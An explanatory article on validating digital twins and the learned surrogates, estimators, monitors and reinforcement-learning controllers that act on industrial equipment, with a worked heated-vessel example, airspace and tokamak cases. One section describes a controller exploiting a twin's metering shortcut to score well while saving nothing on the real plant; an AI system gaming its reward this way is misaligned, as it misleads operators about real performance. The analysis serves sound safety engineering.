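# Assuring machine-learning components that control physical equipment in industrial digital twins

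## What is an industrial digital twin, and where does machine learning act on equipment?

An industrial digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, such as a boiler, a bottling line or a stretch of railway, that receives data from that system and helps people or software predict or influence its behaviour. Engineers use twins to test changes before making them, plan maintenance and choose settings for running equipment. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) dates the concept to a 2002 presentation by Michael Grieves at the University of Michigan, but NASA was already working this way in the 1960s, and simulations on the ground helped bring the Apollo 13 crew home.

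Many twins now include learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of explicit programming. Some only draw a curve on a screen, but others set the power of a heater or the position of a valve, where a software error affects the plant itself. Operators and regulators therefore have to decide beforehand how much each component may do. That decision depends first on the kind of twin and on how the component's output reaches the equipment.

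### What makes a model a twin

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) follows an older classification with three categories, based on how data moves between the plant and the computer. In a "digital model", people transfer the data by hand. An ordinary offline simulation is a digital model, and it stays the same when the plant changes. A "digital shadow" receives plant data automatically but sends nothing back automatically, so it only monitors the plant. The term "digital twin" applies only when data flows automatically in both directions.

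Two international standards define a digital twin without requiring it to control equipment. ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2023), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 30173, defines a twin as a digital representation of a "target entity", with data connections that let the physical and digital states converge "at an appropriate rate of synchronization". It has a separate entry, "control loop", for a link in which the digital side sends back data that modify the behaviour of the real thing. ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2021), which opens the ISO 23247 series on manufacturing, has a looser definition. It requires a "fit for purpose" representation synchronised with something observable in a factory, such as a machine, a process, a material or a member of staff. It lists real-time control as one application, alongside predictive maintenance and off-line analytics.

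The British government's guidance, *Digital Twin (official)* (2025), is much stricter. A twin must belong to a single known physical entity, allow data to flow both ways, and predict how that entity would respond to a stimulus. It must also match the entity to a known tolerance, without systematic over- or underestimation, inside a stated "validation envelope". This envelope, more generally called the validation domain, is the range of operating conditions in which someone has compared the twin with the real equipment. A model checked between two temperatures can be trusted between them, but at some point outside that range it stops being valid. If the equipment unexpectedly leaves the validation domain, the guidance calls for reassessing the twin immediately.

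The same guidance allows a twin to be connected, semi-connected or disconnected, depending on whether its inputs come from the plant, from a mixture of plant and simulation, or from simulation alone. Developers usually train a machine-learning controller on a disconnected copy, where its mistakes can't affect the plant. The copy can become a connected twin again only if it still mimics the plant accurately.

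A display that mirrors a machine's state in real time can satisfy the ISO/IEC wording and still fail the British test, because it predicts nothing. It also fails the definition that Chen and colleagues take from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which requires a twin to have predictive power and to drive decisions through two-way interaction. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of studies of digital twins demonstrated any feedback from the virtual side to the physical one. A safety engineer can therefore tell little about a product's risk from the word "twin", and needs to know what flows back to the plant and what acts on it there.

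### Four roles for learned components

A vessel of liquid might have an electric heater, a temperature sensor and a digital twin that tracks both. Such a system can use machine learning in four places.

Machine learning can replace a slow physics model. A detailed simulation of heat spreading through the liquid divides the vessel into small cells and repeatedly computes the temperature of each, which may take longer than the heating itself. Engineers can run that simulation many times in advance and train a neural network, known as a surrogate model, to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. A surrogate does not control equipment directly, but it affects the equipment when an optimiser relies on its forecasts. In model predictive control, for example, software uses the model to test many sequences of heater commands, sends the first command of the best sequence to the plant, and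 repeats the search at the next step. If the surrogate underestimates how fast the liquid heats, the optimiser will choose too much power. Chen and colleagues observe that developers commonly judge surrogates on offline accuracy and not on the decisions that result. This is a weakness because a surrogate with a small average error can still have a large error under the conditions the optimiser selects.

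A learned component can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures. For example, a vessel's only thermometer may be in its wall, while product quality depends on the temperature at the centre. A trained estimator infers the centre temperature from the wall temperature, the heater current and recent history. If a controller uses the estimate as input, a wrong estimate has the same effect as a faulty thermometer.

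The third role is the learned controller, whose output sets or changes what the equipment does. Developers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, which *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes as trial and error guided by rewards and punishments. For the vessel, the software might gain reward for every second near the target temperature and lose some for overheating. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each observed state to an action. The main reason to train in a twin is that trial and error on a real heater would involve real overheating. However, the controller adapts to the twin, including any errors in it.

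Finally, a learned component can serve as a monitor. It compares live readings with the patterns of normal operation and raises an alarm when they differ, a task called anomaly detection, which Su and colleagues survey. Usually, an operator responds to the alarm. Designers can also let the monitor switch the heater off or hand control to a simpler program itself, but then a false alarm stops production without an operator's approval.

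Only the controller is built to issue commands. The surrogate, the estimator and the monitor affect equipment through whatever program or person uses their output. Putting an operator in between is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because recommendations that staff always accept have nearly the force of commands. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies, warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety-critical information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. False alarms also do harm by distracting the people who have to deal with them.

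### From the sensor to the site

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers commonly arrange it in levels using the Purdue Model. The table follows CISA's version and adds the heated vessel.

| Level | Equipment | At the vessel | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, heater | Source of training data |
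| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and similar devices | The controller that drives the heater | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | The operator's display and target temperature | Early signs of equipment trouble, alerts to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of plant data | Batch schedule, temperature records | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
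| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT systems | Orders, energy costs | Workflow tools, large language models, analysis of exported data |

Measurements travel up this hierarchy and instructions travel down. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors, pumps and heaters in a fixed, rapidly repeating cycle. The levels above it work more slowly and mostly set its targets. A twin that draws on plant records and needs a lot of computing power tends to run on a server at a higher level, so its commands normally pass through a PLC on the way to the equipment. Programmers can therefore set up the PLC to reject or limit those commands.

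Almost every use in the table is observation or advice. The nine agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to keep a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Su and colleagues, by contrast, make autonomous management by language models and software agents the last of four stages in the development of twins, after modelling, mirroring and intervening. Their account describes where research is heading and does not justify letting an agent run a heater today.

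### A bottling line where the controller keeps the last word

In a 2026 laboratory experiment, a digital twin sent commands to bottling equipment without taking over control. *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the work. Jessica Ortiz, Víctor Andaluz, Marlon Llamuca and Christian Carvajal, of two Ecuadorian universities, published it that September in *The International Journal of Advanced Manufacturing Technology*. A Siemens PLC controlled the equipment, a small module that transports, detects, positions and fills bottles. The twin was a three-dimensional replica of the module in Unity, a video game engine.

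An operator inside the replica could request a start, stop or reset of the line, or a change to an operating setting. Before anything moved, the request went to the PLC, whose own program determined whether to carry it out. The replica then received the machine's resulting state.

Of 100 such cycles, 99 succeeded. A full cycle, from the request to the updated picture, took an average of 302 milliseconds, including about 180 for the process itself to respond. That is fast enough for a person at a screen. For unattended control, the failed cycle matters more than the average time. A controller that issues a command every ten seconds issues 8,640 a day, so losing one in a hundred would mean about 86 lost commands a day. A hundred trials are too few to tell whether the true failure rate is close to one in a hundred.

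The researchers also had 26 people use both the replica and a conventional operator screen. Participants took about as long with either, but made fewer errors and reported a lower workload with the replica. They were students, however, and all used the conventional screen first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

By the stricter definitions, this twin barely qualifies. It reproduced geometry and machine states but not the physics of liquid entering a bottle, and it sent back a human operator's requests rather than its own predictions. No learned component commanded the line. The experiment is evidence for a way of dividing authority in which a learned controller could take the operator's place. *Digital Twin (official)* makes much the same division a requirement for calling something a digital twin. The twin may inform the control system, and the plant may run less well without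 it, but the control system must function safely when the twin is absent.

### Control, protection and the safe state

A PLC that checks requests is still part of normal control, the system that keeps a process at its target. It can have a programming error or act on readings from a broken sensor. Hazardous plants therefore add protection that does not depend on normal control. The engineering discipline concerned with this protection is called functional safety.

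Harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk lies below what society tolerates in that setting, so safety is a matter of degree and partly a social judgement. A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard is absent or tolerably small. A safety function is an action that a system must perform to reach or keep that state when a given hazard arises. For the vessel, this means cutting the heater's power when the liquid gets too hot. A safe state can also require equipment to keep running. If the vessel's contents produced their own heat, for example, a cooling pump might have to stay on.

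IEC 61508, the basic international standard in this field, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level has a target for how often the function may fail. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might call for SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls for SIL 4.

An independent trip is a protective shutdown with its own sensor, logic and actuator, separate from normal control. On most days it does not act. If the vessel thermometer used for normal control fails, the trip can still shut the equipment down because it does not rely on that thermometer.

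### The heated vessel

The vessel and all its numbers are invented. The liquid normally sits at 80 °C. An independent trip acts at 95 °C, and damage begins at 110 °C. A learned controller, trained in the twin, sets the heater's power every 10 seconds. Full power raises the temperature by 0.2 °C per second, and each new command takes a further 20 seconds to take effect.

Once full power takes effect at 80 °C, the liquid reaches the trip temperature in 75 seconds and the damage temperature in 150. The controller has less time than this to act, because a command to cut the power has no effect for 20 seconds, during which the liquid warms by another 4 °C, and the liquid also warms by 2 °C between decisions. If the heater is at full power and the liquid is at 89 °C when a decision is due, the controller must reduce the power immediately, because the next decision comes at 91 °C and would take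 effect at 95 °C, just as the trip acts. A person can't usefully approve commands at this pace all day, so a "human in the loop" here can only supervise and intervene.

If the controller's thermometer slips partly out of the liquid and reads 35 °C too low, the controller keeps heating until the reading reaches 80 °C. By then the liquid is actually at 115 °C and damage has begun. A trip that shared this thermometer would also read 80 °C and never cut the power. A trip with its own sensor cuts the power when the liquid reaches 95 °C. Even if the hot element keeps warming the liquid for another 20 seconds, the temperature peaks at about 99 °C, which is 11 °C below the point where damage begins.

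A bad sensor is only one way the learned controller can fail. It may have trained on a wrong model. If the twin had a delay of 5 seconds where the real heater has 20, the controller would learn to cut the power about 3 °C too late. It may also meet unfamiliar conditions, such as a new liquid that gives off heat as it warms, and still produce commands as usual even though nothing in its training resembled them. Even a correct decision can do harm if it arrives late, since each missed decision at full power adds another 2 °C. Finally, the plant can change after the controller has started out working flawlessly. Mineral scale on the heating element might stretch the 20-second delay to 40, which would double the overshoot from 4 °C to 8 °C, because the controller would still cut the power as it would for a clean element. Engineers use the term "drift" for this growing mismatch between model and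 equipment.

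## How is a twin checked against the real plant?

Suppose a twin gives the vessel's heater a delay of 5 seconds when the real delay is 20. The twin can match the plant for hours while the liquid stays at 80 °C, because the error appears only when the heater's power changes. Engineers therefore need comparisons that could expose a fault, and they work in a set order of verification, calibration and validation.

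### From equations to held-out data

Verification checks that the software correctly solves the equations its designers chose, and it needs no data from the plant. If the equations say full power warms the liquid by 0.2 °C per second, ten simulated seconds at full power must add 2 °C, and a finer time step should hardly change the result. *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), a recommended practice from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, also calls for qualifying the conceptual model, meaning the choice of what to represent. A model that ignores the heat lost through the vessel's walls will still be inaccurate even if its code has no errors.

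Calibration adjusts the unknown numbers in the model until its output fits measurements. Several sets of numbers may fit equally well. Suppose one version of the twin warms by 0.22 °C per second from the heater at full power and cools by 0.02 °C per second from heat loss through the walls, while another has values of 0.25 and 0.05. Both warm by 0.20 °C per second overall, so both match a full-power heating run. With the heater off, the first cools by about 1.2 °C in a minute and the second by about 3 °C. Björklund, Lundteigen and Haugen (2023) describe the same problem with batteries in *Life-cycle Considerations for Trusting a Digital Twin for Safety Demonstrations*. A low voltage may come from higher internal resistance, lost capacity or slower movement of ions, and the reading alone doesn't show which. If the model lacks important physics, calibration can also hide the gap by pushing a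 parameter to a false value. Chen and colleagues mention physically impossible estimates, such as a negative stiffness.

Validation compares the calibrated twin with measurements not used to build it. For the vessel, engineers can distinguish the two versions using the cooling run, but not the heating run, because they chose the numbers to fit the heating data. Calibration selects the candidate with the smallest error on the calibration data, so that error is usually lower than the error on new data. The gap tends to be larger for a neural network, which may have enough adjustable weights to reproduce the noise in its training data. A similar gap develops more slowly if the twin fails validation and engineers adjust it and retest it on the same data, because after a few rounds they have calibrated it to that data too.

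Held-out data must also be separate from the training data. Two temperature readings taken ten seconds apart are nearly identical, so training on one and testing on the other is a weak test of the twin. Holding out whole batches or whole days is safer.

Even then, plant records can mislead if operators chose their commands for unrecorded reasons. Suppose they turn the heater down whenever a batch generates its own heat, and the logs don't show the type of batch. In the logs, low power then coincides with fast warming. A twin fitted to them will pass a test on held-out logs from the same period, but it will forecast too low a temperature when a learned controller applies full power to a self-heating batch. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) argues that twins need a causal assessment and proposes a general statistical procedure for one.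 For this vessel, the simplest remedy is to run tests in which engineers set the power without regard to the batch.

### Ground truth has its own error

All these comparisons use measurements of the real equipment, known as ground truth, and measurements have errors too. If the twin and the thermometer typically differ by 0.5 °C, and the thermometer's own random error is 0.3 °C, the twin's error is about 0.4 °C, because the squares of unrelated errors add (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5²). If the thermometer's error isn't stated, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the twin.

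Constant errors are harder to find. If the thermometer always reads 1 °C low, calibration builds the same error into the twin, so the two agree. Only a separate reference thermometer will reveal the error. Time stamps can also be wrong. At full power, one that is 10 seconds late makes a perfect twin look wrong by 2 °C.

### Where the data run out

A year of readings near 80 °C hardly widens the validation domain, because those readings provide almost no evidence about 94 °C. Chen and colleagues make this point about checks during operation in general. Before operation, engineers can plan experiments across the whole range, but a running plant provides data only from the conditions in which it happens to run.

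The real plant enters dangerous states least often. The vessel's trip cuts the power at 95 °C, and the temperature then peaks at about 99 °C. Damage begins at 110 °C, so if the trip works, there will be no readings between 99 °C and 110 °C, and nobody wants to heat the vessel that far on purpose. But a twin used to test safety measures has to be accurate in this range.

Björklund and colleagues consider a seabed battery that must close a safety valve if power from the surface fails. Their proposed twin would test the battery's management software by simulating drifting sensors, lost data and overheating. They accept that physical experiments can cover only some faults, so engineers have to infer that the twin still works outside normal conditions. To support this inference, they want models built on physical laws, a documented range for each parameter, evidence that anything left out doesn't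 affect safety, and a clear statement of the operating range. These documents let a reviewer find a bad assumption but don't replace data, and the case study was theoretical, with no measurements of how well the twin extrapolates.

Engineers can fill part of the gap by introducing faults deliberately. Lloyd's Register, a ship classification society, certified a twin of a ship's voyage data recorder after more than 1,000 normal and adverse test cases, including dozens in which testers introduced physical faults. At the heated vessel, engineers could disconnect a sensor or delay a command while heating a harmless liquid, with the trip in service. That would show how the twin performs under faults below 95 °C. Above that temperature, the twin would still rely on physics and any tests the manufacturer had done on a similar vessel.

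### Three ways to measure the mismatch

A free-running prediction starts from a measured state and receives the same commands as the plant, but no further measurements. Engineers then compare its path with the recorded one. Over M held-out runs, the mean absolute error h steps ahead is

E(h) = (1/M) Σ |ŷₘ(h) − yₘ(h)|

where ŷₘ(h) is the twin's prediction at step h of run m, and yₘ(h) is the measurement.

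Whether a twin passes the check can depend on h. Suppose the twin underestimates warming by 0.05 °C in each 10-second step. This error is far smaller than the thermometer's random error of 0.3 °C, and the twin's drift never exceeds 0.05 °C if it takes in a new reading at every step. Without those corrections, the error accumulates to 60 × 0.05 = 3 °C after ten minutes. A forecast of 92 °C would then mean liquid at 95 °C, where the trip acts. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel, giving about √60 × 0.05 = 0.4 °C. When a controller trains inside the twin, no real readings correct the simulation, so one-step accuracy is weak evidence that the twin is fit for training.

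Single predictions also hide variation between runs. At 0.2 °C per second, the vessel needs 100 seconds to go from 60 to 80 °C. Suppose half the real batches take 90 seconds and half take 110. A twin that always predicts 100 has the right average, but no real batch behaves like that. The Wasserstein distance measures the difference between the two distributions:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

F(x) is the share of the twin's results at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for the plant. In this example W is 10 seconds, which is how far the predicted times would have to move on average to match the real ones. A related measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between F and G at any value of x. It has no units and equals 0.5 in this example.

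A twin that predicts a range instead of a single number can be checked by its coverage, the fraction of held-out results that fall inside their predicted intervals. For 90% intervals, coverage should be close to 0.9. Suppose 150 of 200 results fall inside, where 180 were expected. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the count is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2, so the shortfall of 30 is about seven standard deviations. That is far too large to be due to chance, so the intervals are too narrow.

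That calculation depends heavily on the results being independent. Chen and colleagues warn that readings from a running plant are correlated in time, which makes thresholds of this kind unreliable. If the 200 results came from 20 batches, and the ten results in each batch always fell inside or outside together, the standard deviation would be about 13 and the shortfall only 2.2 standard deviations, which would still be a reason for concern, but a much weaker one.

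High coverage alone isn't enough, since an interval from 0 to 200 °C will contain nearly every reading but is too wide to be useful. Engineers can use conformal prediction to widen intervals that are too narrow. In a simple version, they take the twin's errors on a separate set of data, find the size that 90% of them stay below, and extend the interval that far on each side of the prediction. The method guarantees coverage only on average, and only while new data resemble that separate set. It could cover 93% of readings near 80 °C and half of those near 94 °C, and still average 90% if few readings came from the hotter range.

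### Ignorance and random variation

An interval may be wide because nobody has studied the conditions, or because the plant itself varies randomly. Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty "epistemic" and the second "aleatoric". If no one has measured the vessel's heat loss at 94 °C, a few test runs will reduce the uncertainty. If batches differ in volume by a few per cent, more runs will give a better estimate of the variation but won't remove it, so the controller will have to keep a margin.

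Which variation counts as random depends partly on the model. If staff start weighing each batch and enter the weight into the twin, much of that variation becomes a known input.

Common machine-learning methods tend to capture only one kind of uncertainty. An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task, and differences between their predictions are a sign of ignorance. But the networks may all predict a heating time of 100 seconds even though real batches take 90 or 110. Quantile regression trains a model to predict percentiles of the outcome, such as the 5th and 95th. It can learn how batches vary, but it becomes unreliable where data are sparse, and may give a narrow interval at 105 °C that the data don't support. Chen and colleagues add that summing the widths from the two methods doesn't generally produce a calibrated interval, and they consider how to combine them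 an open research problem. For now, the dependable check is coverage on held-out data, reported separately for each part of the operating range.

### The twin of UK en route airspace

A twin of British airspace shows how developers can organise these checks, and how much work remains even with plentiful data. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built it to train and test AI agents that give instructions to simulated aircraft, not real ones. The twin covers the London Area Control Centre's airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

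*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026) uses a method called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), which Burr, Anderson and colleagues describe in *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins*. Developers state a goal and support it with narrower claims, each linked to evidence. They also write down the context, their assumptions and why they chose each test. TEA comes with an open-source tool for building the argument. Safety engineers have long used arguments of this form in safety cases, and TEA extends them to goals such as accuracy and fairness.

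The top claim is that the twin, which also reproduces NATS's basic training course, "has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". Accuracy is how closely the twin matches ground truth. Fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, which depends on whether it includes everything relevant in enough detail and obeys physical laws. A twin could place every aircraft accurately in ordinary traffic and still lack fidelity because it can't represent some instructions. For example, this twin doesn't yet support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

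Keane and colleagues divide the argument into four parts:

- The data pipeline must match the real world.
- The virtual airspace must replay those data correctly.
- The trajectory predictor must match the replay.
- The AI agents must receive correct information and be open to assessment.

Each part depends on the ones before it, and the division helps to locate errors. Radar positions arrive about every six seconds, and the replay loses some detail between them. Comparing the predictor with the replay keeps that loss out of the predictor's score. A separate test measures the loss. Records can also be wrong. If an instruction to descend when ready is recorded as an instruction to descend now, a simulated aircraft will start down too early however good the predictor is. The team uses radar data to find the actual delay and corrects the label.

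The trajectory predictor is the main learned component. It starts from BADA, the standard model of aircraft performance, whose equations relate thrust, drag and speed to the rate of climb or descent. Machine learning then corrects some of these quantities. For drag during a descent, the correction has the form

D(h) = μ(h) + Σ αᵢ φᵢ(h)

where h is altitude, μ is the average drag curve, and the φᵢ are typical ways in which flights depart from it. The weights αᵢ come from a distribution learned separately for each type of aircraft. Drawing new weights gives another plausible flight, while leaving them at zero gives a single best estimate. The physical equations help to rule out impossible paths.

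For the single estimate, the framework measures errors along the track, across it and in height, both after six seconds and over the whole interval from one instruction to the next, resetting the prediction to the replay each time. At a minimum, the errors must be smaller than BADA's by a statistically significant amount. The developers must show this separately for each manoeuvre and aircraft type, because a good overall average could hide a bad result for one of them.

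*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compares the twin with BADA, the standard model, for descending Boeing 737-800s over one week of traffic. The twin's mean error in airspeed was 27% lower, at 16.8 knots against 23.0, and its error in the rate of descent was 44% lower, at 566 feet per minute against 1,009. These are large improvements, but BADA is a modest benchmark here because nobody had tuned it to London's airspace. The test week also began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues give July to September 2019 as the training period, so some of the test flights may have been used to fit the model. A week from another year would be a stronger test.

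To check the range of possible flights, the developers compared generated descents of the same aircraft type with a held-out set. In the table, "transition" means the altitude at which aircraft switch between flying at a set airspeed and flying at a set Mach number.

| Quantity | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed above the transition | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
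| Airspeed below the transition | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent above the transition | 0.145 | 180 ft/min |
| Rate of descent below the transition | 0.149 | 187 ft/min |
| Time to bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

The last row means that the share of flights that have finished descending differs between the twin and reality by at most about 16 percentage points. The typical shift in time is 32 seconds, or about five radar updates. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these distances. For now, they judge the twin by whether the distributions look similar and whether the model is improving.

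The framework also includes a calibration curve, which applies the coverage test at many levels. For instance, the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles should contain the real value 95% of the time. The continuous ranked probability score measures the area between the predicted distribution and the single value that occurred. It generalises the mean absolute error and lets the developers compare, for example, climbs with descents.

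A replica of NATS's training simulator gave the clearest pass. The developers replayed 31 exercises, each with the instructions from 32 trainee runs, and compared aircraft positions every six seconds. Instructors had suggested that average differences below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation controllers must maintain, would hardly affect conflicts between aircraft. The average differences were well below both limits in all 31 exercises. However, this test largely compares one simulator with another, so it provides little evidence about real aircraft. An average over a whole exercise can also hide one badly simulated flight, which the framework addresses by including the maximum error on each trajectory.

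Another part of the twin uses large language models to write new traffic scenarios. The pass mark is 100% on basic checks, such as the number of aircraft and routes. GPT-5 reached this mark for traffic without conflicts after automated feedback on its mistakes. Controllers would have to judge scenarios for more complicated requests by eye.

Keane and colleagues write that "we do not yet claim that our Digital Twin has been assured". Their framework sets out the evidence still to be produced and the thresholds it must meet. Its goal is accuracy and fidelity, not safety, because the twin is for training and testing. For operational use, they would want stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and measures of the worst errors instead of averages. They also leave open whether the twin can be assured separately from the agents, since the two together may behave in ways that tests of each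 would miss.

### Scaling the work to the decision

Project Bluebird chose its own thresholds, but industrial companies can start from DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of digital twins* (DNV-RP-A204, 2023), which replaced a 2020 edition. Its main idea is that the effort put into assurance should match the harm a wrong answer could do. Björklund and colleagues describe the 2020 edition as making assurance proportional to the consequence of the twin supporting an incorrect decision. In *Taking digital twins from hype to real value*, DNV says the current edition's work processes and technical requirements both depend on how critical the application is.

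The first step is to define which decisions the twin will support and what information those decisions need. The developers then assess the risk of relying on that information, which determines how much confidence they need in the twin. Eriksson, in *Quality Assurance of Digital Twins*, adds a scale of sophistication, from descriptive twins through diagnostic and predictive ones to full automation, so that requirements can be specific to each level. The requirements cover the twin's functions, its operation over time, the computing platform (including data quality and cyber security) and the organisation that builds and runs it. A specification for each model states its use, required accuracy, data needs and simplifications, and qualification means showing that the model meets this specification. Assurance continues after installation because the plant and the software will change.

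The vessel's twin could be wrong by 3 °C without much harm if it is only used to estimate tomorrow's electricity bill. Using the same model to train the heater's controller requires far stronger evidence of its accuracy, especially for delays and for temperatures near 95 °C.

In 2023, DNV assessed Cognite Data Fusion, a software platform for industrial data, under the earlier edition. Its experts used interviews, documents, demonstrations and audits to examine matters such as risk assessment, data quality, sensor systems, change management and the maturity of the organisation, as DNV described to Oil IT Journal (2023). The assessment is useful evidence about a supplier, but DNV left the risks of using the product to the contracts between Cognite and its customers. The vessel's operator still needs measurements from the plant to find out how many degrees a particular twin will be wrong by.

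### Does validation for one use carry over to another?

If assurance depends on the decision, validating a twin for one use may provide little evidence that it suits another. *Specific Intended Uses* (2016), by Reed of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, requires the intended use of a ship-stability simulation to be defined before formal validation begins. A twin of the heated vessel with a 5-second delay instead of the correct 20 seconds would forecast daily energy use almost perfectly, because 15 seconds hardly matter over a day. It could pass every test for that purpose and still train a controller to cut the power 3 °C too late. More daily totals wouldn't reveal the error, because they contain almost no information about the delay.

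Much of the evidence for one use of a twin can be reused for another, even though the verdict can't. Checks of the code, the thermometer's error and the quality of the records don't depend on whether the twin forecasts energy or trains a controller. DNV's practice for simulation models recommends reusing component models that have already passed assurance. Keane and colleagues likewise expect to extend their argument to new uses, such as training human controllers, by adding claims and tightening thresholds. The vessel's twin would need new tests of sudden power changes, free-running predictions over the length of a training episode, and coverage near the trip temperature.

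This reply saves work, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Chen and colleagues point out that evidence about separate components doesn't guarantee how the whole system will behave when the components affect one another. A slightly late temperature estimate and a slightly slow heater model might each pass alone but together cause an overshoot. The operator therefore has to retest the complete system for each new use. This is especially important for a learned controller, because training can lead it towards states where the twin is wrong.

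## How does a learned controller move from the twin to the plant, and what results have plants reported?

A controller trained in a twin will eventually encounter a condition that the twin models incorrectly. Engineers can prepare for this during training, but they won't find every error then, so they introduce the controller in stages, each giving it more influence over the equipment.

### Training by trial and error

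Reinforcement learning works with a state, an action and a reward. At the heated vessel, the action is the heater's power for the next 10 seconds. The state is the information the controller receives before it chooses that power, and it has to include the last two commands as well as the temperature. A command takes effect after 20 seconds, so those two commands have already fixed how much heat the liquid will receive over the next 20 seconds. The right response to liquid at 88 °C depends on whether they were for full power or none.

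The reward is a score that the twin returns after every step. A simple version subtracts one point for each degree away from 80 °C, and another 100 points whenever the liquid is above 90 °C. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

G = Σ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (about 17 minutes) has 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

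At first the software chooses powers almost at random and records what happens. Many methods use these records to train two neural networks. The "critic" estimates G for each action in each state. The "actor" chooses the actions, and training shifts it towards those with high estimates. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) used this arrangement for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. Training used 5,000 copies of a simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days. Only the actor ran on the tokamak, where it had 50 microseconds to compute each command. The critic could be much larger because it was used only in training and had no such deadline.

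### How training exploits the twin's errors

Suppose the vessel's twin also deducts points for electricity but, through a programming shortcut, reads the heater's power only once a minute. A controller that commands zero power at that moment and full power for the other five steps of each minute loses no points for the electricity it uses. Training reinforces this strategy because it scores well. On the real vessel, it would save no electricity and would wear out the heater's switch. Comparing the twin with plant records wouldn't expose the shortcut, because no ordinary controller behaves this way.

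Even without a programming mistake, every twin overrates some actions and underrates others, and a search for the highest score favours the overrated ones. If 100,000 equally good actions had independent, normally distributed prediction errors, the top-ranked action would look better than it was by about 4.4 standard deviations. Errors in a real model are correlated, which reduces this overestimate, but it still grows as the search widens.

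An experiment on the TCV tokamak may show the same problem. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, 2023) trained one controller with a standard reward and another with a stricter reward for matching the plasma's target shape.

| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
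| Standard reward | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. The comparison rests on one plasma discharge per controller, so chance could explain the reversal. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the training range, and that the stricter controller performed worse there. Both newer controllers still outperformed the older one, so work in simulation had helped up to a point. Once a controller's simulated error is much smaller than the mismatch between twin and plant, a further reduction is weak evidence of improvement on the plant.

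### Training for an imperfect twin

One countermeasure is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's uncertain parameters from one run to the next. For the vessel, engineers might draw a delay between 10 and 40 seconds for each simulated batch and hide the value from the controller, which then has to learn a policy that works tolerably across the whole range. Degrave and colleagues randomised the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also gave the simulated sensors and power supplies realistic delays and errors.

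This protection reduces performance somewhat. A controller prepared for a 40-second delay has to cut full power 8 °C below the target, although 4 °C would be enough on a clean heater, so batches take longer to warm up. The protection also covers only the variations that someone thought to include. For example, varying the delay, however widely, does not prepare the controller for a liquid that produces its own heat.

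Another countermeasure is to penalise actions whose results are uncertain. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller for the cooling plants of large buildings, built by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. An ensemble of ten networks predicts how much energy each possible action will use. The controller normally picks the action with the highest

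score(a) = −μ(a) − α σ(a)

where μ(a) is the average predicted energy use, σ(a) is the spread of the ten predictions, and α sets the size of the penalty. It discards any action for which the average prediction of a limited quantity, such as a water temperature, comes within α spreads of the limit. In the trials α was 1. If the vessel had a limit of 90 °C, an action with a predicted peak of 88 °C and a spread of 1 °C would pass. One with a predicted peak of 87 °C and a spread of 4 °C would not.

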